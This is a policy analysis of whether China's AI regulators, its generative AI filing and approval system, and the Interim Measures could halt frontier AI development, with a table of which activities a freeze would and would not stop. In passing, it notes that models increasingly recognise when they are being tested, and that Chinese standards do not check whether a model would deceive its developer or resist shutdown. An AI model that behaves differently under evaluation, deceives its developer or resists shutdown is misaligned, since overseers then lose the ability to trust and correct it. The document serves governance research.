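# Chinese AI regulators and safety bodies as potential pause mechanisms

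## What a pause would require and who governs AI in China

In debates about advanced AI, a pause is a temporary stop to a specified part of frontier development. Frontier development means building models at or near the highest capability yet reached, including training them, testing them and using them inside the company that made them. Chinese developers trail the leading American ones by months rather than years, so if only one country stopped, the other would have time to catch up or pull ahead. Any proposal for a lasting pause therefore has to account for China.

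China already has institutions that look relevant to a pause. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, reviews generative AI models before companies may offer them to the public. In February 2025, a group of Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Western governments. Beijing designed neither to halt research. Whether they could do so, or whether other powers would serve better, depends on what a government would need to make all its leading AI developers stop.

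A pause would need a way to detect danger, an authority to decide whether to pause, the power to bind developers, rules that cover the right activity, and a way to prove to others that the activity has really stopped.

Detection depends on a trigger, meaning the finding, event or threshold that starts the pause. Some developers have written triggers into frontier safety policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes these policies as advance commitments to test for dangerous capabilities and to take set measures once a model crosses a threshold. It is hard to measure whether a model has crossed one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades 35 measures that a halt might use by how ready the technology is. It gives limits on the computing power used in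 training the top grade, but puts limits on a model's capabilities in the middle grade, for measures that still need significant work. Testing has also become less reliable, partly because models now more often recognise when they are being tested, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. There is little public evidence from China. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by the social enterprise Concordia AI in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations.

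Someone has to decide when to start a pause, on evidence that others will probably dispute, and later when to end it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", in a post quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing. The people who know most about testing models often have no authority to give orders, while the officials who do have it lack the means to test. The American testing centre, CAISI, examines models from the leading companies under voluntary agreements and cannot block a release.

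The authority needs a lever, meaning any power that can make developers stop, whether or not lawmakers created it for that purpose. Barnett and colleagues regard computing power as the main point of intervention, because officials can track advanced chips, switch them off and inspect the data centres that house them. A licence, an export permit or a phone call to a chief executive could also be a lever. The lever has to work on every leading developer at once, because a company that continues while its rivals stop gains an advantage over them.

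A rule can bind everyone and still leave out work that advances AI, and a cap on computing power is the usual example. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) objects that even a cap below the level in common use would not pause development, because better training data and algorithms would keep raising capability. For the same reason, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines a ban on large training runs with restrictions on research.

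Proof of compliance matters because governments may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust rivals to do the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes this point, but also takes the history of arms control as evidence that extreme shared risks can bring rival powers to cooperate. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan adds that the longer a pause lasts, the faster that proof has to arrive. Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader halts, a follower that secretly continues from the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. Because both countries keep installing chips, the same secret effort begun in month 24 would take only 5.74 months. Monitoring has to tighten to match, and under Gan's assumptions it costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit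 to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates for real countries. The shrinking response time is less sensitive to the assumptions, because it follows from chips accumulating while AI development is paused.

### The stages of frontier development

A pause would be hard to apply to all the relevant work because developers build a frontier model in several stages, and each can continue for some time without the others.

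Developers first pretrain a network to predict text and other data from an enormous collection of examples, in a run that can occupy a very large cluster of chips for weeks or months. Pretraining is the easiest stage to see from outside, which helps explain why so many proposals target it. Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts problems in mathematics, programming or office work, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Engineers can repeat this many times on one pretrained model. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training. If a government banned only new pretraining runs, developers could still improve existing models through post-training.

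The company's staff then use the finished model internally, often before the public hears of it. They use it to write code and run experiments, including those that lead to its successor. In the last stage, release, the developer sells access to the model or publishes open weights, the model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. The developer can withdraw a paid service, but it cannot recall weights that other people have already copied.

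Stopping only a model's release keeps it from customers but leaves the developer free to train and use it. This might even help research. In Gan's model, the same chips serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, so chips no longer serving customers could do more of the other two, though the company would lose the revenue that pays for them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which developers give up frontier research but may keep serving their existing models.

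Anthropic provided a real case in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive called a pause infeasible and undesirable but argued for slowing down (Amodei, 2026). He also disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining would be delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

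Other research at Anthropic continued during the six-week pretraining delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic had also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on the next one. If the company kept to that while AI took over more and more of its research, Lifland's forecast is that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These delays are longer than the one from the six-week pretraining delay, but the comparison is not quite like for like, since the pretraining delay happens once and the 14-day wait would apply repeatedly. The forecasts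 are also very uncertain.

Barnett and colleagues similarly distinguish between restrictions on training, post-training and inference (running an existing model). If a dangerous model is already finished, only restrictions on inference help.

### The Chinese bodies

The Communist Party holds political authority in China, and the ministries work under it. The Party's 2018 plan for reorganising itself and the state includes the principle that the Party leads everything (Xinhua, *中共中央印发《深化党和国家机构改革方案》*, 2018). Many offices have both a Party name and a state name, an arrangement known in Chinese as "one institution with two names" (China Media Project).

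The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the state's internet regulator and censor, and also the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (US-China Business Council, *Cyberspace Administration of China/Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission*, 2021). Xi Jinping chaired that commission in 2021. The chair is now Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, according to the China analyst Sheehan in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* The CAC has written and enforced most of the country's binding AI rules, including those on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. For most of the time it has regulated AI, it was mainly concerned with political content. The CAC and its subordinate bodies have turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks, autonomous agents and loss of human control only in about the past two years.

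NPC Observer's chart *State Council aka Central People’s Government* (2023) lists three other bodies as constituent departments of the State Council, China's cabinet. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI and technical standards, and it co-signs the CAC's regulations. In April 2026 it and nine other agencies issued rules on the ethical review of AI research, with MIIT in the lead, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

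According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) was the key agency for AI from 2017 to early 2020. It still funds major projects and advises the leadership, and since 2023 it has served as the office of a revived Party commission on science and technology. Sheehan describes its current role in domestic regulation as largely indirect.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planner and influences funding and the national build-out of computing centres. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently also asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Beijing never announced this role, and Sheehan, the analyst who reported it, could not confirm how it works. The NDRC has been the second signatory on key AI regulations since mid-2023, which fits Sheehan's account.

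Two ministries have narrower roles. The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls and other trade tools, though Asia Society notes that higher-ranking bodies such as the NDRC can intervene in sensitive cases. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing related to software vulnerabilities.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical standards for AI safety under the CAC's guidance. It published an AI Safety Governance Framework with the national computer emergency team in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The framework covers loss of human control and AI help with weapons of mass destruction. It is the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier dangers, but Zhang and colleagues note that it is not binding. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. It does not test models itself, although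 several of its members do. Sheehan heard that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC.

These lines of authority meet only near the top. Cai Qi, who sits above the CAC, and Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science policy and economic planning, both belong to the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees industry, and another vice premier, He Lifeng, keeps influence inside the NDRC, which he used to run. Asia Society describes the division as deliberate, saying Xi balances senior leaders' portfolios instead of putting all of AI under one of them. An order covering every developer and every stage would cut across several of these portfolios. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI, which would include some of the means of detection a pause would need.

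### The developers

Such an order would mostly have to reach private companies. Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), ByteDance (Doubao) and Tencent are large internet companies, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax are younger firms that specialise in AI. None of the seven is a state-owned enterprise. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are non-profit research institutes with state backing, and both belong to CnAISDA.

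DeepSeek shows how quickly the state can gain a stake in a private AI company. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reported in May that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had refused outside money for years and controlled nearly the whole company. In its first outside round, investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages and received no votes. The exception, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, was a state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) used company records to show that by November a second round had brought in the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, as well as Tencent, a direct competitor. A vote and a minority stake give officials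 some influence over the company, but not control of what it trains.

Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, argue that the common picture of a single, top-down national programme leaves too little room for other actors. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, sums up the arrangement between state and companies with an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The "stage" includes power stations and data centres, so the state helps provide infrastructure that developers cannot do without.

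*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) concludes that Beijing struggles to impose order on the AI industry. It describes price wars, including one in which ByteDance cut the price of Doubao by 99 percent, and more than thirty provincial governments that finance rival champions, often against Beijing's priorities. This evidence concerns prices, hiring and subsidies, where the central government has mostly let companies compete, so it doesn't show how they would respond to a direct order to stop. But the rivalry makes partial compliance a serious risk, because each firm, and the province behind it, would profit if the others stopped first.

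## How a model is filed and approved in China

Companies must wait for clearance from the CAC before they offer a generative AI product to the Chinese public. China has three procedures for putting such products on record, and English-language accounts often call all of them "registration". The procedures differ in what they cover and how closely officials review the products.

### Three procedures

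The algorithm registry is the oldest of the filing systems. The CAC introduced it in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos, news or products a user sees. Companies could launch a service first, then had ten working days to submit details of the algorithm and their own assessment of its security. Later rules extended the registry to synthetic media and then to generative AI. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the registry as largely a formality. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 about guiding AI companies through the system.

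The generative AI filing is much more demanding, although the law barely mentions it. Article 17 of the Interim Measures, the 2023 rules on generative AI services, requires providers to carry out a security assessment and then use the existing algorithm registry. But the CAC added a second procedure, with a longer dossier and direct testing of the model. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice came first and formal legislation might follow. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement, under which a generative product goes through both procedures.

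The requirement applies to services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, but the rules don't define either phrase. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) finds that in practice the requirement covers every AI service open to the public, including image generators and the interfaces that outside programmers use. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes apply it to products meant only for businesses. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

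Application registration is for products that run on another developer's filed model. A travel company whose assistant sends each question to a filed chatbot through an API would normally need only this registration. According to the Guangzhou city government's guide to the three procedures, the local cyberspace office handles the registration, and the company does not have to submit a safety assessment report.

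The boundary between the last two depends mainly on who controls the model. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a consultancy's guide for companies entering the market, says a business needs the full filing if it has developed its own model, runs an open-source one itself or has changed a model's weights. A business that just writes prompts for a filed model may need only registration. A company that fine-tunes a copy of Alibaba's Qwen therefore needs its own filing.

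### One chatbot's route through the filing

Under Guangzhou's guide, a company that has trained a model and wants to launch it as a chatbot reports to Guangdong province's cyberspace office and obtains a filing form. Some of Bit Wise's sources said companies start the process themselves, while others said the CAC asks for the filing after the algorithm has entered the registry.

Much of the early contact is informal. Pi and colleagues describe repeated consultations with local CAC offices outside the online system and find no explicit legal basis for them. Beijing's office offers companies one-to-one guidance, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (GMT8 Press, 2026).

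The company then assembles a dossier describing the model's functions, its training data and how the service moderates content. The company attaches the user agreement, the privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also writes a safety assessment report based on its own tests.

Officials get access to the product as well as the paperwork. Under the Guangzhou guide, companies provide two kinds of test account, one with their extra content filters on and one with them off, so officials can also see what the model writes without those filters.

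The provincial office checks the documents and runs a safety test. If the chatbot falls short, the office explains what has to change, and the company revises the documents or adjusts the model before it tries again. Bit Wise's interviewees described several rounds of fine-tuning before officials were satisfied. Some said the CAC had outsourced testing to other organisations, which they did not name. The interviewees disagreed about whether provinces test models or only forward the documents to Beijing. According to the Guangzhou guide, both the province and Beijing test models, but other provinces may work differently.

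After the province approves the model, the central CAC reviews the documents again and does its own technical assessment. A model that passes receives a filing number, while one that fails has to restart the filing process.

Provincial offices publish new entries as they come in. Guangdong had 266 by 24 November 2026, according to Yicai's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The central CAC compiles a national list, which it has updated every two months this year. The company must display the model's name and number in its product, and it has ten working days to report changes to the information it filed. Bit Wise's sources also said that the CAC stays in contact with companies after launch, much as it does with social media platforms.

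A typical filing probably takes a few months, but the available estimates are weak and don't establish a national average. The only official figure among them is Beijing's two-month average from February 2026, which the city announced at a press conference promoting its digital economy and which may not include the informal consultations. Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial adviser, estimates three to six months for the generative AI filing, two to three months for application registration, and two to five months or more for the algorithm registry. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* gives a shorter estimate for the algorithm registry of up to 40 working days, or about eight weeks.

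### What the assessment measures

Developers test their own models against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for the filing. Some of the companies that have to meet it helped write it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and MiniMax. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

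The standard mostly assesses what a model writes. It lists 31 kinds of risk in five groups and calls for the developer to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31.

| Group of risks | Categories | Minimum questions per category | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
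| Violations of other people's rights, such as defamation | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a developer can choose the subjects of the other 870. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank and judge the answers by hand. They then draw another sample of at least 1,000 and check those answers with software. In each sample, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard applies this pass rate to the model's unprocessed output, which probably explains why officials want an account without filters.

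Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions that the chatbot should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 or more. The other contains questions that it should answer, and there it may refuse no more than 5 percent. This second bank must include questions on China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by making the chatbot decline every question about politics.

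The standard also covers training. Before collecting data from a website or other source, the developer has to sample the content, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of it is "illegal and unhealthy". The finished data must then pass a manual check of at least 4,000 items with a score of 96 percent, and a larger automated check with a score of 98 percent. Developers also have to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The standard sets no limit on the size of a training run or the capability of the resulting model.

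Only three of the 31 categories are clearly political: inciting subversion of the state, harming national security or the national image, and inciting separatism or social instability. The other five in the "core socialist values" group cover terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, harmful falsehoods, and anything else the law prohibits. The whole group must make up at least a fifth of a 2,000-question bank, and a developer could raise that share to nearly two thirds.

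Political content counts for more in the other parts of the test. The standard sets a minimum of 200 blocked keywords for each category in the "core socialist values" group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but no minimum for the remaining groups. The bank of questions that a chatbot should refuse needs to cover only those two groups.

The standard does not test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it would deceive its developer or resist being shut down. TC260 deals with loss of human control in its separate AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0. A developer could add weapons questions to the question bank under terrorism or national security, but a chatbot that gives an unsafe answer to one question in ten still passes the main test. That failure rate might be tolerable for insults, but not for instructions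 on growing a pathogen.

Officials may run further tests in private. The CAC does not publish what it looks for, but all the insiders Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 expected content security to be its top priority. The CAC's concerns have widened since then, so its tests may have changed.

It is also uncertain how closely developers follow the standard. In its introduction, CSET questions whether officials can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Under the standard, developers should repeat their own assessment after an important update, but officials are not required to test the model again.

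### What the totals count

The latest national totals are 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications as of 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The two figures count different procedures, and their sum is not the number of models.

The earlier totals for filed services are consistent. Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) gives 64 for December 2023. Another 238 filings in 2024 brought the total to 302, the figure in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The 446 filings in 2025 brought it to 748, the figure in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). MLex dates its total from April 2024, when the CAC began publishing the list, but the filings add up to 748 only if the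 64 services from 2023 are included.

Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports 48 new filings in January and February 2026, and its next update reports 72 in March and April. Another 120 in May and June brought the total to 988 services by June 30, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Date | Filed services | Registered applications | Source |
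|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | not given | Cui |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| March 2025 | 346 | not given | CAC notice |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 | TMTPost |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Each later total exactly equals the previous total plus the new filings, so the CAC apparently does not subtract services that have closed. The totals therefore count every service that has ever completed the filing, including any no longer running. They are also a poor measure of frontier development, since a business with a fine-tuned copy of an open model counts as much as DeepSeek does.

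The algorithm registry, where Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025, gives a much larger number. Most of the entries were for generative AI. One product can have more than one entry. Baidu, for instance, registered the consumer and business versions of its ERNIE model separately. DeepSeek had only two entries, and the earlier one appeared seven months before the company launched the model that made it famous.

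### A filing or a licence

The Chinese term for filing, 备案 (*beian*), means putting something on record. If the CAC only keeps records, it cannot use the procedure to hold back a model. Bit Wise describes two opposing views among scholars. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Sheehan argued that regulators treated the process more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

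The evidence since then mostly supports Sheehan. Officials test the chatbot before launch, and the company cannot lawfully offer it to the public without a filing number. The law firm Han Kun (2026) lists the filing among the entry requirements that investors check before funding an AI company, and calls it the service's "identity card".

Pi and colleagues similarly describe China's system as approval before a product reaches the market, with the algorithm registry and the generative AI filing as two tracks. They base this on a comparison with the British government's register of algorithms, using official documents from both countries, including laws, guidance and submission templates. The comparison covered the registers' aims, legal basis, coverage, information requirements and upkeep, and they also counted and classified the published entries.

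Britain's register covers the public sector, mainly central government. Departments describe their own tools, and nobody has to approve an entry before a tool goes into use. The 2022 entry for one police tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse included a commitment to an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the entry still had no assessment and no mention that the police had put the tool on hold. British entries give the public more detail than the CAC, which releases little more than an algorithm's name, owner and purpose. But a Chinese company that fails its review is not allowed to launch, and one that launches anyway risks removal from app stores, fines and, in extreme cases, prosecution of the people responsible.

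The comparison is stronger on China's formal procedures than on how officials apply them. Pi and colleagues relied on public documents, so they could not observe how officials verify a dossier or whether regulators have enough staff to do it properly. Bit Wise's interviews cover some of this, but they are more than two years old, and the interviewees said the procedures kept changing.

Evidence of refusals is hard to find because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can adjust the model and try again, though this may take some companies a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that about 45 percent of the country's 305 models had completed the filing. Officials had not necessarily turned down the rest, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned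 to offer them to the public.

The best-known case of delay is Apple's. Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, reported in July 2026 that the company's AI features had cleared Chinese regulators. The filing number in China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) contains the digits 20250616. If these are the date Apple applied, the review took about 13 months, but China Daily does not explain them. Apple is also a foreign company, so its experience may not be typical of Chinese developers.

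Officials and app stores have also removed products, but the published figures do not show how often a missing filing was the reason. In July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store took down nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked permits, according to lawyers at Han Kun. The store cited the earlier rules on synthetic media. In July 2026 the CAC announced that a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree, which does not say how many had no filing.

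Other official behaviour fits a government that wants most applicants to succeed. One district of Shenzhen has offered companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register. In August 2024, CAC head Zhuang Rongwen promised to streamline the filing and lower its cost to companies. The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, more than two a day. The filing procedure can still be a licence even if it approves nearly everyone who persists. The CAC appears to have used its power mainly to make companies change their models, and no published case shows it refusing a model for being too capable.

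The CAC could apply stricter tests without building a new system. Pi and colleagues describe the filing as scaffolding to which regulators keep adding requirements. The CAC has already used the filing to enforce the labelling of AI-generated content. In December 2025 it published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, and those rules took effect in July 2026. By the end of October one such service had completed the filing. A test for dangerous capabilities could be added in the same way, although the officials or contractors who now check a chatbot's answers would need different expertise to run it.

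## What withholding approval stops and what it leaves running

If the CAC withholds approval of a company's filing, the company cannot launch its chatbot in China, but it may still be free to train its next model, because the Interim Measures regulate services. China Law Translate published an English translation of the 24 articles, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

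### The articles that bear on a halt

Under Article 2, the Measures apply to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that "research, develop, and use" the technology without offering it to the public there.

The authorities added this exclusion after the CAC published its draft in April 2023, as the newsletter Pekingnology points out. Sun and Zeng compare the draft with the final text in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* and think that comments from legal experts and from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime probably prompted many of the changes. Han Kun wrote in July 2023 that the exclusion greatly reduced the compliance burden during model development. It also reassured companies that wanted to use AI for their own work. The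 CAC later used the same scope in its draft rules on companion chatbots, which the news site Huanqiu reprinted.

Article 7 comes closest to regulating training, and it names pretraining explicitly. Providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information and try to improve the quality of their data. A developer with a public chatbot is a provider, so a regulator could argue that these duties also apply when it trains a successor that has no users yet. Han Kun, however, reads Article 2 as placing development without a public service outside the Measures. Article 7 also requires providers to follow the "regulatory requirements" of the departments in charge, which might let officials add conditions later. But the article concerns only the handling of training data, and it gives officials no clear power to limit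 the size of a training run or the capability of the resulting model.

The Measures sometimes even require more training. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training and report the problem to the authorities.

Article 17, the basis of the filing, lists no grounds for refusing a filing and sets no deadline for a reply. The CAC can therefore probably delay a launch for a long time without formally refusing it.

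Under Article 19, officials may inspect generative AI services, and the provider must explain the source and type of its training data, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. The official Chinese text also requires the provider to explain the scale of the data, where the English translation has "models". The article requires explanations and "necessary" technical and data support, so Sun and Zeng may go too far in thinking that companies must hand over the actual data and algorithms. An inspector could still learn a good deal about the model behind a public chatbot. However, the article does not mention computing power, and it gives no right to inspect a model that has never been part of a service.

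Article 21 refers first to the penalties in other legislation, including the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws have no penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service concerned. The draft also allowed them to terminate a service and impose fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but Sun and Zeng found that the final version dropped both.

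Fines are still possible under the other laws. The *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) sets fines and other civil penalties for companies that run online services. According to the law firm CMS, an October 2025 amendment added app shutdowns to the existing penalty of website shutdowns. Article 21 also allows police penalties and criminal prosecution where a company breaks those laws.

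These penalties all require a violation. Suppose a chatbot passes every required test, and its developer then finds that the underlying model can help design a pathogen. The discovery might justify a pause, but it would not by itself put the developer in breach of the filing rules. Officials could look for a violation elsewhere, perhaps under Article 4's broad ban on endangering national security, or they could act without a clear legal basis. Article 21 of the Measures allows officials to suspend a service, but the Measures contain no power to suspend a filing.

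The CAC has plenty of practice removing things from public view. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that a national campaign against false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps and over 49,000 accounts. App stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo were rechecking apps they had already listed. The penalties Xinhua described all involved accounts, websites and platforms open to the public, and none involved a training run.

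### One laboratory under a freeze

A hypothetical Chinese laboratory has a popular chatbot and is pretraining a new model while its researchers use an older one to write code and run experiments. It sells access to customers abroad, publishes open weights, and supplies models to Chinese companies and the military. In this example, the CAC has a valid legal reason to stop accepting the laboratory's filings and suspend its existing ones, and does so.

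| Activity | Does the order stop it? | Relevant provision |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot in China | Yes | Articles 17 and 21 |
| Other companies' public apps that call the laboratory's model | Probably | Article 17, through the filing they depend on |
| Pretraining and post-training of the new model | No | Exclusion in Article 2; Article 7 covers training data only |
| Researchers' use of the older model | No | Exclusion in Article 2 |
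| Access sold to customers abroad | No | Article 2, limited to the mainland public |
| Publication of open weights | Unclear, probably not | Articles 2 and 22, which do not mention downloads |
| Models that Chinese companies use internally | Mostly not | Exclusion in Article 2; older rules on synthetic media may apply |
| Military use | No | Article 2, since there is no service to the public |

The chatbot would have to close, and other products might close too. Companies whose registered applications call the laboratory's model would have to switch to another developer's, even though they had broken no rule.

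A freeze on new filings alone would be much milder. The existing chatbot would stay online, and the laboratory might be able to improve the model behind it. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 recorded a change to the filing information of only one of well over a thousand services. Developers update their models far more often than that, so many updates probably never appear in the notices. The CAC would have to freeze updates as well as new filings to keep a stronger model from the public.

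Pretraining would continue, because the laboratory never needed the CAC's permission to start it. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that Chinese rules require checks before deployment, while measures to reduce catastrophic risk during research and development remain underdeveloped. If officials found that the laboratory had trained on unlawful data, they could try to use Article 7, then order it to correct the problem and fine it under the data laws. But the heaviest penalty in the Measures themselves is suspending a service, which in this example has already happened.

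The laboratory's researchers could also keep using the older model, since Article 2 excludes use as well as development. The Measures do not require the laboratory to tell the CAC about a model it uses only internally.

The Measures do not cover sales abroad because the customers are not members of the mainland public. Under Article 20, the CAC can have foreign services blocked if they reach users in China. Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that some companies might launch overseas first while waiting for approval at home. A laboratory under a freeze could do the same, unless the government stopped it under a separate power such as export control.

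It is less clear whether the freeze would cover sales to Chinese businesses. Article 22 counts a company as a provider even if it offers its service only through an API, but under Article 2 the service still has to reach the public. Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion, published on the CAC's WeChat account, which supported excluding internal use and the supply of AI from one organisation to another. Officials have sometimes asked for filings for business products anyway. They could also use the rules on synthetic media that took effect in January 2023. Han Kun notes that if a service can sway public opinion, those rules require both the company that runs it and its technical suppliers to register their algorithms. The CAC might therefore be able to extend the freeze to some business sales, but it would have a much weaker case against a bank whose staff use a model on the bank's own servers.

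The exclusion in Article 2 does not name the armed forces, but it covers their classified systems because these offer nothing to the public. Suspending the laboratory's services might also have no practical effect on military users. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that government, financial and military users who hold a model's weights can run it offline and adapt it to classified data. No supplier can then cut them off. Cheung and Wang say this is one reason Beijing supports open weights.

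### Whether lost income would slow the research

A release freeze could still slow training indirectly, because the lab would lose the chatbot's revenue and the conversations it might learn from. It could also lose investors, who check for a filing.

How much the lost revenue would hurt depends on where a developer's money comes from. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have large businesses outside AI that can pay for research. The younger companies have less other income, but they do not all rely on Chinese consumers. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that publishing weights makes a company famous and brings in business through its API and other partnerships. Li added that openness was the only way for Zhipu to enter the American market. Chinese media reported a disagreement at Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish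 all the weights and managers who cared more about API revenue. An API mainly serves programmers and businesses, and the freeze would not cover some of those customers.

These accounts describe strategy but do not give the share of any developer's income that comes from Chinese consumers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Domestic sales may not be very profitable anyway, given the price wars among Chinese developers.

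Investment is probably the more serious weakness. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 figures for private AI investment of $9.3 billion in China and $109.1 billion in the United States. With so much less private money around, a Chinese start-up that lost its investors could have trouble replacing them. But a freeze does not take back money a company has already raised. Zhipu sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion (roughly US$4 billion) in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree. A company with that much cash could probably finish a training run lasting weeks or months before the loss of its chatbot forced it to cut back.

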